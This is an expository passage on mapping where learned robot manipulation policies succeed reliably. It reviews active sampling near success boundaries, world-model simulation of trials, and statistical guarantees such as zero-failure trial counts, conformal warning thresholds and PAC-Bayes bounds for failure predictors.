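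Software can also grade runs by computing how far each one was from breaking a written rule. For a robot that pushes a bowl, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote the rule that whenever the robot makes contact, its hand must stay above a certain height. The highest scores went to runs in which the robot never touched the bowl, because a robot that makes no contact cannot break the rule, so a graded label is useful only if its zero point matches success at the actual task.

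### Getting enough failures

Robot datasets contain few failures, because people mostly record demonstrations for a policy to imitate. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of robot training data, lists failures and recoveries among the kinds of data that remain scarce. Adding failed demonstrations would help a policy learn to recover, but estimating p(x) requires runs of the policy itself, because a human operator controls the robot in demonstrations.

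Deliberate testing supplies the trials, and it works best when testers vary the conditions enough to make the policy fail. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in ordinary use fails only about once per hundred runs, and so few failures give little information about where the success region ends.

Human interventions are another source, and Rabiee and colleagues' navigation system learned from failures that an operator signalled. But when an operator stops a robot arm that seems about to drop a cup, nobody finds out whether it would have dropped it. Suppose that out of 100 runs from one condition, 80 succeed, 10 fail and an operator stops 10. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 80%. Leaving them out gives 89%, which is probably too high, since operators step in mostly when a run is going badly. The true rate is between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the stopped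 runs would have succeeded, so at ε = 0.15 the condition could fall on either side of the boundary.

Trials take the fewest resources to run in simulation. Ye and colleagues note that a simulator can run trials in parallel, with almost no extra resources per run, and return contacts and object positions as well as success signals. They also note that it only approximates the physics.

### Sampling near the boundary

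Counting successes treats every condition separately. The seven factors of *LIBERO-Plus*, with five settings each, give 78,125 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take more than 1.5 million runs. But a policy that grasps a cup at one position will probably also grasp it a centimetre away.

A Gaussian process uses this similarity. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, usually less strongly the farther apart the points are. After some trials, the Gaussian process gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ for every point, tested or not. The standard deviation is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

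Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning*, used Gaussian processes to learn when a robot's skills work. They separate the context, such as the sizes of a cup and a bowl, from the control parameters that the robot chooses, such as how far to tip the cup. Each trial returns a score g, which is positive for a success. For a given context, the aim is to find the set of control parameters with g > 0. (A fixed policy makes its own choices, so for such a policy only the context would remain.)

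Finding where a function crosses a threshold is called level-set estimation. It needs different trials from a search for the best pour, which would keep repeating pours that already work. Wang and colleagues chose trials with the straddle rule, which picks the point with the largest value of

ψ = −|μ| + 1.96σ.

The first term favours points whose predicted score is close to the threshold at zero, and the second favours points where the prediction is uncertain. If ψ is negative, the model already assigns more than 97.5% probability to the point's score being on one particular side of the threshold.

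Suppose a robot pours from a cup held at different distances from the centre of a bowl. The score runs from −1 when everything misses to +1 when everything lands in the bowl, and after a few trials the model makes these predictions:

| Distance from centre | μ | σ | ψ | Probability that g > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.60 | almost 100% |
| 4 cm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 69% |
| 9 cm | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 16% |

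The rule picks 9 cm, where the pour will probably fail but the model's prediction is very uncertain. If most of the contents miss and the new prediction there is −0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, ψ at 9 cm falls to −0.50 and the robot tries 4 cm next. It never tries 0 cm, where the outcome is nearly certain.

The last column is the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ. It partly measures ignorance, so it can differ from p(x). If pours were perfectly repeatable, a pour from 4 cm would always succeed or always fail, and the 69% would reflect only uncertainty about which. If pours vary naturally, the 69% combines that uncertainty with the variation between pours, and only repeated trials can separate the two.

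In a simulated two-dimensional kitchen, Wang and colleagues applied the rule to pouring, scooping and pushing, each described by eight or nine numbers. It needed far fewer trials than two neural networks did to recommend reliable actions. The researchers then drew 50 actions at a time from inside the learned regions. On average, about 4% of the pours, 3% of the scoops and 21% of the pushes failed. One reason for the failed pushes may be that the researchers used a relative cut-off when no action met a strict confidence requirement. The region then included every action whose estimated chance of success was at least 95% of the best available action's. This makes sense for planning, because a planner needs something to try, but an empty region would be better for deciding where a robot may work unsupervised.

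The follow-up, *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (Wang, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), switched to a PR2, a two-armed robot. A pour now had eleven parameters and a scoop had nine. USB scales under the cups and bowls weighed the wooden beads and dried chickpeas before and after each trial, so no person had to judge the outcome. The robot also reset the scene itself, so people only had to clean up spills and swap the objects.

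The researchers compared models trained on about 50 random trials, about 100 random trials, and 50 random trials followed by about 50 chosen by the straddle rule. Each model then picked its most confident action for cups and bowls that were not in its training data. The results below cover only the cases where the robot could find a way to carry out the action. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

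| | Successful pours | Successful scoops |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random trials | 24 of 26 | 8 of 9 |
| About 100 random trials | 23 of 25 | 11 of 14 |
| 50 random, then about 50 chosen | 28 of 28 | 13 of 14 |

The model trained on chosen trials failed only two fewer pours and two fewer scoops than the model trained on the same number of random trials. This test also reveals little about the boundary, because the most confident action normally lies deep inside the region. A better test used 133 random pours and 81 random scoops with the new objects, and the model trained on chosen trials again did better, learning to separate successes from failures faster. However, the researchers seem to have collected only one set of training trials of each kind, so it is hard to know how much luck was involved.

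In simulation, models trained on the score also predicted success or failure better than models trained on yes-or-no labels. If success means pouring at least 90% of the contents, pours of 89% and 91% are nearly identical but get opposite labels. A Gaussian process trained on the labels treats this as heavy noise at the boundary, and Wang and colleagues warn that the straddle rule could then keep sampling there indefinitely. Their method therefore suits tasks where the degree of success can be measured, but most evaluations of large robot policies record only success or failure.

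### Weighting failures by how often they occur

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a Gaussian process to yes-or-no outcomes and pass its output through a logistic function, which keeps the predicted failure probability q(x) between 0 and 1. This gives a surrogate model that can predict failures at hundreds of thousands of conditions with little compute and without running the real system.

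The method also needs an operational model w(x), which states how often each condition occurs in use. The overall probability of failure is

P(fail) = ∫ w(x) f(x) dx,

where f(x) is 1 if the system fails at x and 0 otherwise. In each round, the method picks three new conditions to test:

- The first has the highest uncertainty σ(x), multiplied by a power of w(x), so that the tests cover the whole space but start with common conditions.
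- The second has the highest value of q(1 − q) + 0.1σ, multiplied by the same power of w(x). Since q(1 − q) peaks at q = 0.5, this sharpens the boundary between success and failure.
- The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region, in which common conditions are more likely to come up.

The power of w(x) shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, so rare conditions get their turn later.

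In a small test with two separate square failure regions and 90 trials, using all three aims estimated the failure probability to within 4% of its true value on average. With boundary sharpening alone, the error was 94%, because that method tends to find one region and keep running trials there. Combining the aims did not improve the map in this test, as exploration alone classified 98.0% of the space correctly, compared with 97.8% for all three. With 999 trials, the combined method classified at least 99.8% of the space correctly on all three test problems, slightly more than evenly spread or random trials did.

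The main test case was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. A flight simulator produced the images, which varied in the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but its estimated probability of failure in use was only 0.58%. If the 999 tests had been drawn at random from the operational model, they would have found about six failures.

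The two figures differ so much because the method deliberately searches for failures, which often occur in rare conditions. The tests covered descent angles from 1 to 7 degrees, while the operational model assumes a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of half a degree. Angles above 5 degrees make up a third of the tested range but would occur in only about 3 of every 100,000 approaches. If the true standard deviation were one degree, they would occur in more than 2 of every 100. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends largely on the operational model, and suggest learning it from flight data.

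A competence region does not have this weakness, because how often a condition occurs does not affect whether p(x) reaches 1 − ε. The operational model matters for deciding where to run trials and for working out how often a robot will be outside its region.

Applying the method to a robot policy would require sharpening the boundary at q = ε instead of q = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 suits the runway network, which should give the same answer every time it processes the same image. But a policy's success rate may fall gradually as conditions get harder, and for ε = 0.1 the boundary lies where the failure probability is 10%. Keeping q = 0.5 would concentrate the trials chosen for the second aim where the policy fails half the time, well outside the region an engineer wants to draw.

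The researchers, two of them at Xwing, which funded the work, report using the method to supplement the US aviation regulator's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Work of this kind is rarely so close to practical use. But the runway example has only two dimensions, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials.

### Searching a space without named axes

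These methods need someone to choose the axes first, but for a policy that works from camera images, nobody knows in advance every change that could matter. *RoboMD*, by Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), instead learns its space from images and short descriptions.

The researchers run the policy under varied conditions, such as different table colours, lighting levels and objects, and label each run with its outcome. Two pretrained networks, one for images and one for text, turn each run into features, and another layer combines these into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Training on the labels moves the embeddings of runs with the same outcome close together and the others apart. For two runs whose embeddings are a distance d apart, the loss is d if their outcomes match and max(0, m − d) if they don't, where m is a chosen margin.

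A second program then searches this space for failures. It learns by trial and error, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each step it proposes a point, and the software looks up the nearest recorded run. If that run failed, the program receives a reward. The reward is smaller when the point is far from recorded runs, and the program loses reward for proposing the same point repeatedly. The robot doesn't move during the search, so thousands of steps take only computing time. However, the search cannot discover new facts about the policy, because every reward comes from an outcome already recorded.

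The trained search program assigns each kind of change a probability of being chosen next, and Sagar and colleagues treat these probabilities as a map of failure likelihood. The probabilities are useful for ranking changes, but they are not values of 1 − p(x). They must add up to one over a fixed list of changes, so a policy that fails every time under every change could produce the same map as one that fails one time in fifty under every change. To draw a competence region, an engineer would still have to run trials at several points in the ranking and find where the success rate crosses 1 − ε.

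To test the ranking, the researchers assembled 500 pairs of one successful and one failed case and measured how often each method ranked a pair correctly across three simulated tasks. The PPO version averaged 80.7%. A2C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 75.0%, and two small image classifiers did no better than guessing, at about 50%. GPT-4o with five worked examples was the best of the general vision-language models, at 54.3%. Several others scored well below 50%, which is odd for a choice between two options and suggests they may have been given a harder question. These vision-language models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the gap could now be much smaller.

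Sagar and colleagues also report finding up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language baselines did. This count depends on how finely the researchers divide up the changes. If a dark red table and a bright red table count as different vulnerabilities, the total rises even though the policy is no weaker.

A more important test of a competence region is how well it extends to changes nobody has tried. On 21 unseen changes per simulated task, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%. With a real UR5e arm, the method correctly ranked an unseen loaf of bread as harder than a cube, a milk carton and a drink can. These results are better than guessing, but at 61% accuracy about two in five predictions are wrong.

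The map did help to repair a policy, though the repaired policy then needs a new map. Further training on the failures that the original map ranked highest raised a lifting policy's accuracy from 68% to 93%. Training on all known failures raised it to 85% and used about seven times as much data.

| Method | Size of x | Trials | Label | Do the axes have names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with a Beta posterior | A list of separate conditions | M per condition | Yes or no | Yes |
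| Wang and colleagues, real robot | 11 numbers for a pour, 9 for a scoop | 100 pours, 96 scoops | Graded score | Yes |
| Moss and colleagues, runway network | 2 numbers | 999, all simulated | Yes or no | Yes |
| Sagar and colleagues | 512 numbers | One labelled set, then none during the search | Yes or no | No |

The numbers of dimensions and trials in the table are not directly comparable across studies, because weighing beads gives more information per trial than recording only success or failure, and the eleven pouring parameters had clear geometric meanings. Still, named axes seem the better choice whenever engineers can list the main causes of failure. A search like Sagar and colleagues' is more useful earlier, for suggesting which causes to list. Turning a region into written rules is a separate problem, even when its axes have names.

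### Can simulated outcomes replace real ones?

Simulating the trials would make all of these methods much cheaper. A conventional simulator computes physics from equations that people wrote. A world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict the camera images that will result from a robot's actions. A person or another model labels the predicted video as a success or a failure. World models don't need a hand-built digital copy of the scene, so they could in principle simulate trials in any place that has been photographed.

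*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates estimated by a world model called HF-WM with those from real runs of six policies, each in the same 90 sessions. The estimates differed from the real rates by 2.4 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.98. However, the world model received the sequence of actions that the policy had produced in each session, so this result shows that it can replay a run, but not that it can predict how a policy would react in a new scene.

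World models are also usually judged by how well they match average success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) mainly uses the correlation between policies' real and predicted success rates, and *PiL-World* (2026) uses the difference between two average success rates. Errors on individual runs can cancel in these measures. If a world model predicts success for ten runs that failed and failure for ten that succeeded, the average is unchanged, but twenty labels are wrong. In *DreamTrue* (2026), predicted success rates across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty were too high by only 0.4 points overall, but the typical error for a single combination was 7.1 points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so the error against a real robot could be larger.

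Estimating a competence region requires correct labels for each condition. *WALL-SS* (2026) compared 600 predicted runs, in which the policy reacted to predicted images, with the corresponding real runs, and the outcomes agreed in 527. This 12% error rate is too high for drawing a boundary at ε = 0.1. If real successes and real failures were mispredicted at the same rate, a condition where the policy always succeeds would have a measured success rate of 88%, below the 90% threshold, and would be excluded from the region.

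The remaining errors in *WALL-SS* were mostly optimistic and occurred mainly where the robot touches or inserts something. Optimistic errors are worse than pessimistic ones because the estimated region would then include conditions where the real robot fails. Other world models have the same bias. In a case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction stated that the robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the predicted video showed a clean lift. In the *DreamTrue* comparison, the trend line for the baseline models gave a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds.

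Tu and colleagues found that six existing world models predicted failed runs less accurately than successful ones by nearly every measure, probably because their training data contained too few failures. To compensate, they altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early. Their model, HF-WM, generated several futures for each altered sequence, and training rewarded those that matched the actions and looked physically plausible. HF-WM then followed the robot's actions almost as accurately in failed runs as in successful ones, without having trained on any videos of real failures.

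Other repairs have been less convincing. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), additional training raised recall, the share of relevant cases the model detects, from 53% to 70% at a 10% false-positive rate. But the researchers measured this three quarters of the way through each run, on runs that were also in the training data. When they used the model to choose a robot's actions, they could not establish any improvement in task success.

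*WorldFailBench* (2026) comes closest to testing competence regions directly. It runs the same policies in a world model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot, and checks whether they fail for the same reasons, at the same stage of the task, and under the same conditions. Among seven world models, closely matching the reference success rates did not guarantee a good match on any of these, even for the model that tracked success rates best. A boundary estimated from world-model labels alone is therefore not yet trustworthy.

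Simulated runs can still help decide where to test. Moss and colleagues suggest using simulation to find the predicted boundary, then flying a selection of the safe test points with a real aircraft. However, in preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found it hard to get any benefit from choosing trials carefully in simulation when the resulting model was meant for the real robot. If the simulator is wrong about which parameters matter most, the chosen trials will focus on the wrong ones.

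Engineers could also learn where a simulator can be trusted. In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024) did this for a robot arm that waters a plant, using a simple model that ignored the leaves. A Gaussian process estimated the model's error from real pours, and the robot then planned only with actions that had small predicted errors. It chose practice pours that would both reach the goal and be informative. Each took about three minutes, and performance improved by about 80% after four, although each real-world test covered only five planning problems. The learned region shows where the model's predictions are accurate, not where a policy succeeds. For a world model, such a region would show which simulated labels could replace real ones, and learning it would require real trials that include failures.

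## What can be guaranteed about a learned region?

No number of trials can prove that a policy succeeds at least 95% of the time in a region, because a worse policy can have a lucky streak. But engineers can calculate how many successes in a row would make luck an unlikely explanation. The calculation works for any policy and any robot, provided the trials are independent and drawn at random from the mix of conditions the claim covers.

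### Counting clean trials

Suppose an engineer fixes a region, draws n conditions from it at random and runs the policy once from each. Every run succeeds. If the true success rate in the region were 1 − ε or lower, the chance of such a clean record would be at most (1 − ε)^n. The engineer accepts the region only if this chance is at most δ, a small number chosen in advance:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

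n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the engineer needs 59 trials without a failure. This gives 95% confidence, meaning that a region with a success rate below 95% would pass at most one time in twenty. The Beta distribution from the previous section gives almost the same answer, 58 trials.

If some runs fail, the engineer needs more trials to support the same claim. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934, covers this case. It finds the success rate at which so few failures would have exactly a 5% chance of occurring. At 95% confidence, it requires these numbers of trials:

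| Success rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Robot experiments are usually much smaller than this. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate that the failure rate could be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies without looking inside them, needs about 45 runs without a failure to support a 95% success rate at 90% confidence.

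A policy that meets the 95% requirement can still fail the test. The chance of completing 59 trials without a failure is 55% for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time and 17% for one that succeeds 97% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures makes it easier for such policies to pass, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the true success rate approaches the required one.

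The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because the number of successes is a whole number, so the bound's error rate rarely equals the 5% target exactly. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) avoids this excess caution with a less common bound, computed after adding a random number U between 0 and 1 to the success count. Among all lower bounds with the same confidence, this one underestimates the true success rate by the least on average.

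They tested it on a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with a second red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with other, non-red objects in view. The lower bounds on the success rate, at 95% confidence, were 3.5% and 64.1%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the second setting, but a user who needs 70% could not, even though the measured rate was 76%.

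The random number makes this bound awkward for approving a robot. After 20 clean trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 86.1%, while the randomised bound is 89.1% if U is 0.5 and 100% if U is above 0.95. The randomised bound is mathematically valid, since it is still too high at most 5% of the time. But two engineers with identical results could report different guarantees, and one who drew U again until the bound looked good would have no guarantee.

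### Pockets of failure

These bounds apply to the average of p(x) over the region, whereas a competence region requires p(x) to be at least 1 − ε at every point. Suppose the policy always fails when a cup's handle faces the wall, which happens in 0.5% of the test conditions. The probability that 299 trials include no such cup is 0.995^299, or about 22%. If that happens and the policy works everywhere else, the engineer reports a success rate of at least 99%, which is correct because the true average is 99.5%. But if a customer stores a fifth of the cups with their handles to the wall, the robot will fail a fifth of the time. The engineer would need 598 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures.

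The average failure rate limits how much of the region can have a high failure rate. If the average is at most 1%, conditions with a failure rate above 10% can make up no more than a tenth of the region, since a larger share would push the average over 1%. To limit these conditions to 1% of the region, the average must be at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure to support.

Engineers could instead divide the region into cells and certify each one. Five named factors with four levels each, such as four kinds of lighting and four camera positions, make 4^5 = 1,024 cells. At 59 clean trials per cell, that comes to 60,416 trials. If each takes two minutes, one robot would have to run for about 84 days without a break.

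Even this isn't enough, because with so many tests, some cells can pass by luck. If every cell had a true success rate just below 95%, about 50 of them would still pass. The usual correction relies on the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances. Dividing δ by 1,024 keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance below 5%, but raises the requirement to 194 clean trials per cell, or 198,656 in total. A cell with a 99% success rate would have only a 14% chance of passing, so most cells would remain uncertified even for a good policy.

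The number of trials needed per cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. *CompCPZ* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, shows the same pattern when it calibrates several families of movement at once. The total number of trials still grows slightly faster than the number of cells, and a cell can contain a smaller area of failure that its overall result doesn't reveal.

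### How much of the space is reliable?

Engineers can save trials by estimating what share of conditions a policy handles reliably, instead of certifying which ones. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) do this for policies that perform many tasks in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They sample tasks at random, run the policy several times on each, and compute a lower bound on its success rate. They then count the tasks whose lower bounds reach a threshold B. From this count, their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of all tasks, including untested ones, where the policy's success rate is at least B. If each task is a condition x and B = 1 − ε, that share is the share of conditions inside the competence region.

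The theorem has to allow for the sampled tasks being unusually easy and for errors in the lower bounds, each of which is too high with probability at most β. Requiring all n lower bounds to be right would waste data, so the theorem requires only K of them to be right, and the user can choose the K that gives the strongest result. Allowing this choice requires a union bound over the n + 1 possible values of K, which loosens the guarantee.

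In one experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with β = 0.0001 and an overall confidence of 99%. If all 200 tasks pass, the formula guarantees that the policy reaches the required success rate on about 93% of tasks. When the required rate is 90%, each task needs at least 88 runs without a failure to pass, or 17,600 runs in total. All the experiments were in simulation, with navigation tasks and walking and running robots, and the guaranteed shares never exceeded those estimated from ten million runs per environment.

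Repeated runs from the same condition show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few conditions, but they do not count as independent runs in the zero-failure formula. Ten successful runs from each of six conditions, for example, are not 60 independent trials, because all six conditions might be easy.

### Regions drawn around the data

The zero-failure formula also requires the engineer to fix the region before seeing the results, whereas a learned region depends on them. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time everywhere, and 1,000 trials produce 100 failures. A flexible boundary can exclude all 100 failures and enclose the 900 successes. Applied to those successes, the formula would give a success rate of at least 99.7%. The true rate inside the boundary is still 90%, because the boundary was fitted to chance outcomes in those trials.

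The simplest remedy is to freeze the region and run 59 new, randomly drawn trials inside it. The trials that Wang and colleagues or Moss and colleagues selected to locate a boundary would not count, because they favour uncertain or difficult conditions.

Engineers who can't afford fresh trials can write down a list of M candidate regions in advance, test all of them on the same data, and replace δ with δ/M:

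n ≥ ln(δ/M) / ln(1 − ε).

To support a 95% success rate, the chosen region must then contain 117 trials with no failures if there were 20 candidates, and 328 if there were a million. The required number of trials grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the correction covers only the regions on the list. Moving a boundary slightly to exclude one failure creates a new candidate.

Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far is another way to select results. Suppose an engineer plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 93 trials because the table allows one failure in 93. A region with a true success rate of 95% then has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.5%. An engineer who restarts the count after every failure will eventually approve any policy that sometimes works. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time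 takes about 5,000 trials on average to reach 59 successes in a row, and that many trials are easy to run in simulation.

Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend writing down, before any testing, the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions. Sequential tests allow more freedom because their error rates account for stopping early. Gao and colleagues describe one that compares two policies using 10 to 50 trials. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods with the same error rate and chance of detecting a difference. They also warn that repeatedly using test results to choose among saved versions of a policy biases the final score.

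### Setting a warning threshold

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold for a risk score so that the error rate has a known limit, however good or bad the score is.

Suppose an engineer has risk scores for N failing runs that played no part in training the failure predictor. Then another failing run comes along. Assume that it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the N + 1 runs were equally likely to arrive in any order. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1, so it is the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1). The engineer sets the threshold at the lowest of the N earlier scores. The system then misses the new failure only if its score is lower still, so

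P(miss) = 1/(N + 1).

For the miss probability to be at most 5%, N must be at least 19. With more failures, the threshold can be higher. Setting it at the j-th lowest score gives a miss probability of j/(N + 1), so with 99 failures the engineer can use the fifth lowest score and still have a 5% miss rate.

The bound on the miss rate is the same for any predictor, even a useless one, but better predictors raise fewer false alarms. If the scores were random numbers unrelated to the outcome, a threshold set at the lowest score among 19 failures would trigger an alarm in 95% of successful runs on average.

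Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to a driver alert system and a grasping robot. Their version of the proof is slightly looser, so it needs at least 20 failures for a 5% miss rate, and they recommend about 30 to keep false alarms down. In many of their experiments, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm.

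Setting the threshold on successful runs limits false alarms but not misses. If the threshold is just above the highest score of 19 successful runs, a new successful run sets off an alarm with a probability of at most 5%. The miss rate could be as high as 100%, because no failing run influenced the threshold. Römer and colleagues set thresholds this way, using the highest score from each whole run because an alarm at any moment in a successful run counts as a false alarm. This makes a single threshold quite high, so they also describe thresholds that vary over the run, as does SAFE, a failure detector for VLA policies.

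*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also calibrates on normal runs, but it uses the plain 1 − α quantile of their scores without correcting for the additional run, and so describes its error level as approximate. The omission matters when there are few runs. With 20 successful runs and a 5% target, the plain quantile would be the 19th lowest score, and a new successful run would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

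Successful runs are much easier to collect than failed ones, but people who leave a robot unsupervised care more about missed failures. With enough runs of both kinds, an engineer can compute the highest threshold that meets the miss target and the lowest that meets the false-alarm target. If the first is below the second, no threshold is guaranteed to meet both targets, and the engineer needs a better predictor or a looser target.

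### What the average leaves out

A warning system needs only 19 failures, while a region needs 59 clean trials, because conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee. Its 5% is an average over all the sets of failures the engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one set and keeps using the threshold computed from it.

With the threshold at the lowest of N scores, the true miss rate exceeds ε only if none of the N failures fell among the lowest-scoring fraction ε of all possible failures. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as in the zero-failure formula. For N = 19 and ε = 0.05, the probability is 38%. So more than a third of engineers who followed the recipe would get a warning system that misses over 5% of failures, though the lower miss rates of the other systems would balance this on average. With 59 failures and the threshold still at the lowest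 score, fewer than 5% of engineers would get a system that misses over 5% of failures.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to conformal prediction. In its small test problem, the average miss rate stayed below the 5% target, but many individual predictors exceeded it. Even with more data, such as 99 failures and the threshold at the fifth lowest, the true miss rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%, although probably by less than with fewer failures.

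Farid and colleagues add that reducing the share of bad predictors is difficult within conformal prediction. For a single threshold, however, it is fairly easy, because the spread of the true error rate has a known form. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives it as

C ~ Beta(m, N − m + 1),

where C is the true share of cases handled correctly, and m is the position of the threshold among the N sorted scores, counted from the end where the cases are safest to classify. With 19 failures and m = 19, C has an average of 95% but falls below that 38% of the time. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses this distribution to work out how many calibration examples a chosen level of confidence requires.

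A simpler correction needs more data. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) keeps one calibration set fixed while one simulated car follows another car, so a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets would not be enough. It raises the target coverage by √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of calibration examples and 1 − β is the confidence. For a 5% error rate at 95% confidence, this correction requires at least 600 examples, ten times as many as the exact calculation.

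Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee on the average suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, better than a company with a large fleet. If 500 robots share one badly placed threshold, they all miss too many failures. However, conformal prediction requires only that each new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the new cases can depend on one another, as successive moments of a single drive do. If new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, neither guarantee holds, although some methods try to compensate by adapting the threshold after deployment.

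### PAC-Bayes bounds

A single threshold has one adjustable number, but a neural network that predicts failures has thousands or millions. If engineers train and test the network on the same runs, they face the problem of the winding boundary again. Farid and colleagues propose using PAC-Bayes, which allows this reuse but adds a penalty for it to the error bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that the error is small with high probability over the random draw of training data, not just on average.

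The method works with a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single one. Before seeing the N test environments, the engineer chooses a prior distribution P, and training then turns it into a new distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error in new environments is at most

training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training moved Q away from P. If P gives equal weight to M candidates and Q picks one of them, KL is ln M, the same logarithm that appears in the correction for choosing among M regions. The penalty grows as the network changes more to fit the data. Training minimises the whole expression, so the network fits the data only as far as doing so improves the guarantee.

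The penalty is large when data is scarce. At 95% confidence, even if training leaves the prior unchanged, the penalty is 22 percentage points with 59 environments and 2 points with 10,000. Farid and colleagues therefore trained in simulation. For a drone that avoids obstacles using a depth camera, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. The predictor was guaranteed to be wrong in at most 12.8% of new environments, and in simulation it was wrong in 10.1%. When the researchers hid obstacles behind other obstacles, the guaranteed limit was 15.4% and the error rate in simulation was 12.5%.

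A real drone then flew 15 times in each setting. The predictor gave three false alarms in the 30 flights and missed none of the 11 failures. With a real robot arm that picks up mugs, the results were close to the guarantees, but for one version of the policy, predictions were wrong in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%), slightly above the bound of 13.0%. These are too few trials to confirm or contradict such a bound. The guarantee covers new environments from the same simulator, and it applies to real ones only as far as the simulator matches them.

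A predictor can have a low overall error and a high miss rate. If 5% of runs fail, a predictor that never warns is wrong only 5% of the time. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of cases are failures and, even with unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest overall error never warns. They therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and let the engineer choose how heavily training should weigh each. These bounds depend mainly on the number of examples of the rarer outcome, usually failure.

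### From single states to whole runs

A warning system checks the robot many times during a run, and successive states depend strongly on each other. The conformal argument therefore seems not to apply, since it needs each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a single state from each failed run.

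In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches a policy and stops each run as soon as it looks unsafe. The state at that moment is the run's error state. For each of the N error states, the software computes the distance to the nearest other error state. It then sets a radius r equal to the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of these distances. The suspected unsafe region contains every state within r of a recorded error state. With 19 failures and ε = 0.05, r is the largest of the 19 distances. They prove that the region contains a new error state with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the possible sets of failures.

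The step from states to runs is short. Since a run ends at its first unsafe state, a failed run that never set off an alarm must have had no alarm at its last state either. So

P(no alarm in the run | failure) ≤ P(no alarm at the last state | failure) ≤ ε.

The last state comes from the same distribution as the recorded error states, so the bound holds however strongly the earlier states depend on one another. The argument works only for misses. The theorem doesn't limit false alarms, and each additional check gives a safe run another chance of one.

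An alarm at the last moment also counts as a success under the guarantee, although it may come too late to help. Farid and colleagues' drone, for example, needed half a second to stop. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early, or marking a state from several steps before the failure, so that the region covers states from which the robot can still recover.

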